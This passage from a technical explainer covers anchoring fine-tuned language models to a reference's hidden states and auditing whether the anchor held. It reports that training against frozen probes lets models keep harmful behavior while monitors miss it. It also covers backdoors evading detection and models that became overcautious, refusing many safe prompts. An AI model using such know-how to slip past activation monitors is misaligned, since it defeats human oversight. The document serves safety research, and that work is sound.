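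A separate group, Wehner and Fritz (2025), found a weaker version of the same pattern in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They trained Gemma 3 1B in two ways. In the first, probe scores only decided which of the model's answers DPO should prefer, so no gradient passed through the probe. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% or 15%, and the training probes kept an AUROC of 0.977 to 0.987. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a penalty whose gradient passed through frozen probes. The AUROC ended at 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty.

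The comparison is loose, since the two methods differ in much more than their gradients and each ran once. But fine-tuning on toxic comments resembles anchoring in one useful way, because the data worked directly against the penalty. The penalty hardly helped, as toxic replies rose to 35 out of 100 with it and 38 out of 100 without it. It may have been too weak to matter, since it was a probability with a weight of 1 and so could never add more than 1 to the loss.

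A matching penalty always uses attached gradients, because it compares hidden states on given texts rather than on the model's choice of words, and detaching those states would leave no gradient. But it is less dangerous to a monitor than a probe loss, because it pulls each state back toward the reference state, which the original probe can read. If a state stays within a distance d of the reference, the reading of a linear probe with weights w can change by at most ‖w‖ · d. The original probe should therefore keep working at matched layers on the anchor inputs if d stays small. This bound doesn't cover unmatched layers or other texts, and there seems to be no published test of probes after full hidden-state matching.

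### Scoring the model's text with a frozen copy

Another option is the frozen scorer mentioned earlier, a copy of the model that processes the trained model's text. The reward comes from the copy's hidden states, so the trained model can improve its score only by writing something different. In the two-route model, this penalizes the total change a + b, as long as the change shows up in the text.

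Prasad and colleagues developed the method to reduce hallucinations. Probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model then kept, retracted or corrected each one. The frozen copy processed the response, and another probe estimated from its hidden states whether the problem had been resolved. The reward was that estimate multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, so unreadable or off-topic text received little reward.

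Hallucinations fell by 58% when the trained model ran together with the probes and picked the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Without that help, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original, so most of the benefit came from the correction system rather than lasting changes in how the model answers. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it didn't reduce hallucinations by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on its hidden states as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues caution that further training might change this, because fooling the probe could become easier than learning the behavior.

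Unlike an output KL penalty, a frozen scorer can target one property and leave the rest of the model's output free to change. It may also generalize better than a probe on the model in training. Fel and colleagues tested the models trained on Countdown on chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. Models trained with any of the internal penalties opened the file in at most 0.4% of runs, compared with 30% for the untrained model and 99% after ordinary training on Countdown. Models whose penalty used their own hidden states solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 71% for the model with a frozen scorer. The frozen scorer was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so its advantage may have come from size as well as from being frozen.

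As an anchor, the method works only for properties that the developer can name and find in the copy's hidden states. As described earlier, it also can't detect when a model gives the same answer for different reasons, and it can make a model refuse more harmless requests. A developer who relies on it should therefore keep an output KL penalty for everything the scorer doesn't cover.

### The dispute over training on internals

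Some people who work on AI safety think developers should never train on interpretability signals. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes him and an earlier argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

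The argument for a ban is that developers need an independent check. A model can produce good answers for bad reasons, and looking inside it may be the only way to find out. Once the inspection tool is part of the training objective, a clean reading could mean either that the behavior is gone or that the tool no longer detects it, and the developer gets no warning in the second case. Both *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* and the experiments by Fel and colleagues show that a model can keep a behavior while a monitor of its activations misses it.

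Libon and colleagues reply that this outcome is avoidable. When they updated the probes throughout training, harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved. New probes trained from scratch afterward could still separate harmful from harmless answers, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. They conclude that the evidence contradicts a categorical ban, but they leave open what would happen under stronger optimization.

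They also found that the improvement was hard to undo. When they attacked their models with a standard method that deletes refusal directions, harmfulness scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Their models rarely refused explicitly even before the attack, so it had little to delete, which makes the result less impressive. It still suggests that training on internals can make a model safe in a way that doesn't depend on refusal.

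Fel and colleagues argue that the failures are regular enough to study. In their experiments, a concept that the original probe no longer detected had usually moved to a new direction or into a nonlinear encoding, and a suitable new probe detected it in either case. They also point out that banning probes from training wouldn't keep monitors safe, because ordinary training on outputs can also make a model harder to monitor. For instance, Dingeto's fixed probes failed after continued training that involved no probe. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that long runs can degrade the original probe even with a frozen scorer, and that nobody knows whether their mostly favorable results hold for the largest models.

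Much of the disagreement is about whether correct labels are available, because refitting a probe requires correctly labeled examples of the behavior. These were easy to get in the experiments, since a log records whether a model opened a file and a reader can tell whether an answer explains how to build a weapon. Labeling would be far harder for a model that concealed its aims, which is when developers would most want to trust a probe. The experiments disprove the claim that training on internals always ruins monitoring, but they provide little evidence about properties that no one can label independently.

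*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes that developers may train on any measure of alignment, including internal ones, as long as they keep other measures out of training and those measures don't fail together with the one they used. The last condition is hard to check, since two probes for the same property may miss the same failures.

Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule would also forbid hidden-state matching. The argument behind the rule applies less strongly here, because the penalty rewards staying close to a reference, not just a low reading on a detector. But once the distance is in the loss, a small distance is no longer independent evidence that the model's values haven't changed. For the same reason, a developer who adds a probe penalty to the anchor should train on one probe and monitor the finished model with another, preferably fitted at a different layer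 and on different data.

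## Testing whether the anchor has held

A low matching penalty at the end of training shows only that the hidden states stayed close to the reference's where the penalty measured them. A developer has to test the behavior directly to find out whether it held, then use distances, probes and layer swaps to work out what happened inside the model. This takes at least three models: the frozen reference, the anchored model, and a copy that had the same training without the penalty. A control model, trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, helps separate harmful changes from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

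### Behavior on held-out tasks

The penalty can't replace a behavioral test. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, misalignment returned even though their penalty on 20 harmful features stayed near zero. In one model, misalignment reached about 32% after two passes.

Developers should test the anchor on questions they didn't use to build it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu picked their features with 44 prompts and measured the final results on a separate set. Their penalty looked more effective on the 44 prompts than on the new ones.

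Tests should also include attacks. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to imitate the least harmful of several answers it had written. On plain requests, the model's StrongREJECT score for harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.27. When the attacker began the model's answer with a compliant opening, the score fell only from 0.81 to 0.74.

Tests of harm should also measure helpfulness, because a model that never answers does no harm. When choosing among saved versions of a model, Fel and colleagues therefore required each candidate to keep at least 95% of the original's general ability and to answer at least 80% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive refusal.

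Ruling out rare failures takes many answers. If a model gives no misaligned answers in n independent tries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 answers with no misalignment are consistent with a rate of 1%. Dubiński and colleagues found a rate of 0.41% when they used a Python template, and ruling out that rate would take more than 700 answers in that one context. Repeated answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so it is better to add questions than to sample the same ones again.

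The copy trained without the penalty has to show the unwanted change. If it behaves as well as the anchored model, the training put too little pressure on the behavior to test the anchor.

### Checking for a slack penalty

If the anchored model's behavior changed, the next step is to check whether the penalty constrained it at all. The developer runs the anchored model and the unpenalized copy on the anchor inputs, measures each one's average squared distance from the reference, and divides:

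r = D_anchored / D_unpenalized

A ratio near 1 means the penalty barely restrained the hidden states. In the earlier example, the task pulled a hidden state 2 units from the reference, and a penalty with λ = 10 limited the movement to 0.05 units, giving a ratio of 0.05²/2², or about 0.0006. With λ = 0.1, the state moved the full 2 units, so the ratio was 1. A ratio in between is hard to interpret by itself, so it is better to repeat the training at several values of λ.

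The anchored model may also have moved less because it learned less. A fairer comparison uses the checkpoint of the unpenalized copy whose task loss equals the anchored model's final task loss. The developer should compute the ratio separately for each matched layer, and again for the tokens that moved furthest, since a few very large coordinates can dominate an average.

The control model shows how much movement is normal. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with backdoors and built a control for each, using the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger at or near the top of its list of suspicious words for the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high for the control, which had no backdoor. The ranking reflected what the model had learned to read rather than what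 it had learned to do. If an anchored model has moved no further than its control, the movement alone isn't grounds for suspicion.

### Drift outside the penalty

If the ratio is small but the behavior changed, training probably got around the penalty. The developer can look for the change by computing the same ratio where the penalty doesn't apply.

The change may be in the unmatched layers. If the ratio is 0.02 at every matched layer up to layer 25 but 0.9 at layer 32, the layers above 25 are the likely source. The distance at layer 32 includes everything that earlier layers added, so it doesn't show which layer is responsible. Subtracting the state before a layer from the state after it gives that layer's contribution, and comparing contributions between the two models narrows the search. This comparison suggests a location but doesn't prove it, because a layer's contribution can differ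 just because its input changed.

The same comparison works across texts. A ratio of 0.02 on the anchor inputs and 0.8 on coding templates that the developer left out means the anchor's protection doesn't extend to those templates. Both models have to process identical texts, because otherwise the distance partly reflects the different words. The texts should include answers that the anchored model wrote.

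The output-sensitive distance is meant to detect small shifts that strongly affect the output. A simpler check is to add random vectors of the same length as the real shifts to the reference's hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure the KL divergence in the outputs. If the real shifts change the outputs far more than the random ones do, training has moved the states in directions that strongly affect later layers. A developer who suspects a spread-out change should also add up the signed shifts across tokens, as described earlier.

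### Five levels of monitoring

Distances measure how far the states moved, but not whether a particular concept, such as harmfulness, can still be read from them. Fel and colleagues test this with five levels of monitoring, each of which lets the developer change more of the original probe than the one before.

| Level | What the developer may change | Meaning if this level works and the one before it fails |
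|---|---|---|
| 1. Same probe | Nothing | No earlier level; the original monitor still works |
| 2. Refitted linear probe | The probe's weights | The concept is still linear, but the old weights no longer fit |
| 3. Nonlinear probe | The kind of probe as well | The concept is present but no longer linearly readable |
| 4. Another layer | The layer as well | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
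| 5. Another model | The model as well | The text reveals the concept, but the probes did not find it in the trained model |

Success at level 5 is not evidence about the trained model's hidden states, because the other model uses only the text. In the earlier LEACE experiment on bird pictures, levels 1 and 2 failed at the erased layer, but levels 3 and 4 worked.

An anchor is meant to succeed at level 1. A small distance from the reference limits how far a linear probe's reading can change, so a failure at level 1 should come with a noticeable distance. If it doesn't, either the probe's weights are very large or the developer measured the distance and the probe's reading on different texts.

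AUROC measures only how a probe ranks examples, so it doesn't change when every reading rises or falls by the same amount. Training against a frozen probe can cause such a shift, as described earlier. If the readings fall far enough, an alarm with a fixed threshold stops going off. A developer should therefore also report how many harmful examples the original threshold still catches.

Refitted probes should be scored on examples that weren't used to fit them, and compared with probes fitted in the same way to the reference and the control. They should also be separate from anything used in training. Dingeto trained a language model with small added predictors meant to keep 512 chosen words readable in its hidden states. The predictors reached a low loss by learning to predict that a word was absent, which was usually true. Only a fresh probe showed that the words hadn't become any more readable.

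### The harmfulness runs

Fel and colleagues applied these levels in their harmfulness experiments on Mistral and Llama, testing the probes on 1,000 answers held out from training. Each trained model processed the same answers, so differences in writing couldn't affect the scores.

When gradients passed through the original probe (level 1) during training, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A new linear probe (level 2) scored 0.84 to 0.86, so most of the information was still linearly readable. When the original probe only supplied a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

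The longer Mistral run fits the same pattern: the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, while refitted probes had 0.83 to 0.87. Reversing the original probe's ranking would have given 0.70, so its direction still carried some information, with the wrong sign. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than linear ones. They had a similar advantage on a model trained without any harmfulness penalty, so there was little sign of a new nonlinear encoding. Each setting had only one run.

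The original probe lost about as much accuracy whether the training probe was frozen or refitted, but the models behaved very differently. After 50 updates, the StrongREJECT score was 0.53 to 0.62 with a frozen training probe and 0.05 to 0.07 with a refitted one. By then, the models trained with a refitted probe had also become far too cautious, answering only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. A failure at level 1 can therefore accompany either persistent harmful behavior or a large improvement, so the behavioral test has to come first.

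### When a direction moves but the probe still works

A probe can still work well after its concept's direction has rotated substantially, although developers sometimes track the angle between the original and current directions and treat a large one as a failure of monitoring. Fel and colleagues found a 50-degree rotation in Mistral, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. In the Countdown runs, refitted probes pointed 41 to 49 degrees away from the originals in models where the originals still worked well.

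The reason is that a probe needs only a gap between the two groups along its own weights. Suppose the readings in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ. If Δ is the difference between the groups' average states and w is the probe's weights, then:

AUROC = Φ(wᵀΔ / (√2 · σ))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A probe that reads only the first coordinate, w = (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.92 when the average difference is (2, 0) and the spread is 1. If training changes the difference to (2, 2.4), its direction rotates by 50 degrees, but the gap along the first coordinate is still 2 and the AUROC is still 0.92. If the difference instead stays at (2, 0) while the spread along w grows to 4, its direction doesn't change, but the AUROC falls to 0.64.

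The angle helps a developer decide whether to refit a penalty on a chosen direction, because such a penalty depends on which direction the model uses to represent the concept. To judge a monitor, the developer should measure its accuracy. For instance, in the experiment that kept OLMo 3 7B from becoming more sycophantic, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe's stayed perfect.

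Ordinary training can also lower the original probe's accuracy, as it did for Dingeto's fixed probes, so even a real drop doesn't prove circumvention. If the probe loses as much accuracy on the control as on the anchored model, ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the drop.

### Swapping layers

Probes show where information is readable, but not which layers cause the behavior. A developer can test the latter by building two hybrid models. One joins the reference's lower layers to the trained model's upper layers, and the other does the reverse. With LoRA, this only requires switching off the adapters in some layers.

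| Reference below, trained above | Trained below, reference above | Likely location of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | Behaves well | Above the cut |
| Behaves well | Misbehaves | Below the cut |
| Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Either part is enough, or the parts no longer fit together |
| Behaves well | Behaves well | The behavior needs both parts |

Moving the cut up or down then narrows down the location. The tests should use the inputs on which the anchored model misbehaved, since a hybrid may behave well on all the others.

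A hybrid can misbehave just because its parts no longer fit together. Suppose training flips the signs of both the hidden state in the earlier two-layer model, from (3, 1) to (−3, −1), and the readout weights, from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The trained model still scores 2 and declines the request, but each hybrid scores −2 and complies. A misbehaving hybrid is therefore evidence about the trained model only if the trained model misbehaves too. Cutting at a matched layer where the distance is small makes a mismatch less likely, and incoherent answers from a hybrid suggest that its parts don't fit.

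Ustaomeroglu and Qu used swaps to find out how misalignment had returned despite their penalty at layer 20. Restoring the original model's layer-20 state for each generated token removed the misalignment, so the trained upper layers couldn't produce the behavior by themselves. By layer 20, the original model's state may already largely determine what it will write next, which makes this result less surprising.

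In another test, they replaced only the prompt's hidden states, one layer at a time. Replacing them below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or above. They also considered whether the 20 features had changed their meaning during training. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the hidden states well, which counts against this, though good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its meaning. The new harmful features they found at layer 20 were about 60% as effective at steering misalignment as the original 20. Together, these results place the change at or below layer 20.

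Fel and colleagues swapped blocks of weights between models to find where a successful penalty had acted. They started with a version of OLMo 3 7B that ordinary preference training had made sycophantic, and inserted layers from a model given the same training plus a penalty at layer 17. Inserting a single layer from below layer 17 reproduced up to 20% of the penalty's reduction in sycophancy, while single layers from above it reproduced none. Inserting five consecutive layers ending at or just after layer 17 reproduced up to 76%. Average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the sycophantic model's.

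Swaps can also test the parts of a layer separately. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a coarse-to-fine search that transplants an aligned model's weights into its base model, starting with all the attention matrices, all the MLP matrices, each half of the network and groups of five layers. The MLP transplants worked well, so the search continued with blocks of four MLP layers. Haseeb and Tahir tested single attention heads by putting each fine-tuned head's output into the original model and measuring how far it moved the hidden state toward misalignment. Three of the five strongest head locations were the same in all three of their fine-tuned models.

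A swap locates the change in only one run. A developer who fixes one location has to repeat the test, because training can move the change elsewhere, as Lee and colleagues found.

### Stitching and its blind spots

If a hybrid fails, the lower layers may have lost information that the upper layers need, or they may have kept it in a different form. Model stitching can distinguish these cases by putting a trained translation layer between the two parts, as Csiszárik and colleagues did. If the plain hybrid fails and the stitched one works, training has kept the information but re-encoded it, so the anchor has still failed to preserve the original representation.

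The result depends on how the developer trains the translation layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* compares several training objectives. Training the layer to give correct labels, or to copy the upper model's outputs, can make the test too easy to pass, because the layer may reach the right answers by exploiting quirks of the upper model. Matching the hidden states directly can be too strict, because it also penalizes differences in directions that later layers don't use. The paper proposes a compromise that matches the states at the stitch and at each later layer up to the next-to-last one.

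More fundamentally, two models can appear compatible while relying on different features. Suppose every red object in a dataset is round and every blue one is square, and one model classifies by color while the other classifies by shape. A translation layer can map the first model's "red" to the second's "round", so the stitched model classifies every test picture correctly but would still label a red square as round.

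The paper's remedy is to train the translation layer on artificial inputs. Each one starts as random noise, and the researchers adjust it until the lower model represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. A color-based model might represent a red square and a red circle as the same, but the shape-based model gives different answers for them, so the translation layer can't reproduce both answers. This correctly lowers the similarity score.

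This kind of test could show that an anchored model has stopped distinguishing some harmful requests from harmless ones. But the experiments used small image classifiers, and text is harder to adjust gradually because it consists of separate tokens. For most audits, a plain hybrid is the better test because it uses the hidden states as they are.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

All of these tests require the developer to suspect a particular behavior. Several recent methods instead compare the fine-tuned model with the original and produce a list of words associated with what changed.

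One method averages the difference between the two models' hidden states over the first few tokens of unrelated texts, then converts the result into words with the output matrix. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent used these differences to work out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. It did about as well when the model was compared with the base model from before chat training, even though that difference also includes all the chat training. The method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the models' outputs, and collects the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely across many ordinary texts.

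Other methods use the weights. The change in a weight matrix can be split into simple parts:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, uᵢ is the direction it then writes, and σᵢ is the strength of the response. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors the strongest written directions and flags inputs whose hidden states align with them unusually well. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method flagged 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false alarms. On five backdoored models, it worked perfectly with weight differences, which require the original weights. With the fine-tuned weights alone, it worked perfectly on only two, even with about 10% false alarms. The monitor can flag the behavior only once it appears in the monitored traffic.

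Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weight, activation and output methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, such as a trigger that made the model bring up whales. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behavior. They also trained versions with a penalty for moving away from the original model on ordinary prompts. With the penalty, the activation and output methods ranked these words much lower. The best weight method, which estimates how each written direction would affect the final layer, was mostly unaffected and ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

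A matching penalty keeps the model close to the reference on the anchor inputs. This can hide the traces that activation and output methods rely on, without preventing changes on other inputs. Developers auditing an anchor should therefore run those methods on text unlike the anchor inputs, and also compare the model's weights with the reference's.

Weight methods can fail too. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with the matrices that use them, doesn't change the model's outputs but makes the weight difference look large in every direction. The method also misses changes confined to the matrices that read from the residual stream, because it examines only the matrices that write to the stream. Developers who ran the training can rule out reordering and know which matrices they trained, so these problems mainly affect outside auditors. A real auditor also wouldn't know which word to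 look for and would have to interpret the whole list.

### From results to the next design

The table lists the most likely diagnosis for each pattern of results. "Distance" is the anchored model's distance from the reference on the anchor inputs, compared with the unpenalized copy's.

| Diagnosis | Behavior | Distance | Other evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Unchanged, though the unpenalized copy changed | Much smaller | Original probes work, and both hybrids behave well | Keep the anchor on in later training and retest |
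| Slack | Changed | About the same | Distance and misbehavior both fall as λ rises | Raise λ |
| Changed in later layers | Changed | Much smaller at matched layers | The reference's upper layers restore good behavior | Match the final state, freeze the output matrix and add an output KL penalty |
| Moved to another direction | Changed | Small along the penalized directions, larger overall | The original probe fails and a refitted one works | Penalize all directions and refit any probe penalty |
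| Spread out | Changed | Much smaller at every place | Signed shifts add up, and the output KL is large | Weight shifts by their effect on the output and add an output KL penalty |
| Changed off the anchor inputs | Changed in some contexts | Much smaller, but not on held-out texts | The trained lower layers cause the failure in those contexts | Add similar contexts and the model's own answers |

If the anchored model's behavior is unchanged but its distance from the reference is about the same as the unpenalized copy's, the penalty probably didn't preserve the behavior. The behavior may have survived by chance or because of another part of the training, such as safe examples in the data.

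More than one diagnosis can apply, and fixing one problem can reveal another. For example, a developer who raises λ to fix slack may then find that the change has moved to the upper layers. The direction row applies mainly to penalties on chosen features, because full hidden-state matching covers every direction.

### Changes the audit can miss

An audit can't rule out a failure that appears only with a cue nobody tested. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, and every method they tried missed some backdoor or disguise. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a rare phrase could pass all the behavioral tests, and probes and swaps on the same inputs would show nothing unusual.

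The monitoring levels also have gaps. Fel and colleagues say that a model might encode a concept in interactions among several features, or spread it across layers or token positions, where none of their probes would find it. The levels also depend on labeled examples, which a developer can't get for every property.

Repeated auditing also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a flawed anchor has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck. A developer who tries 20 flawed designs then has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, assuming the results are independent. The safest course is to set aside one group of behavioral tests and one labeled dataset for a fresh probe, and to use them only once, on the final model.
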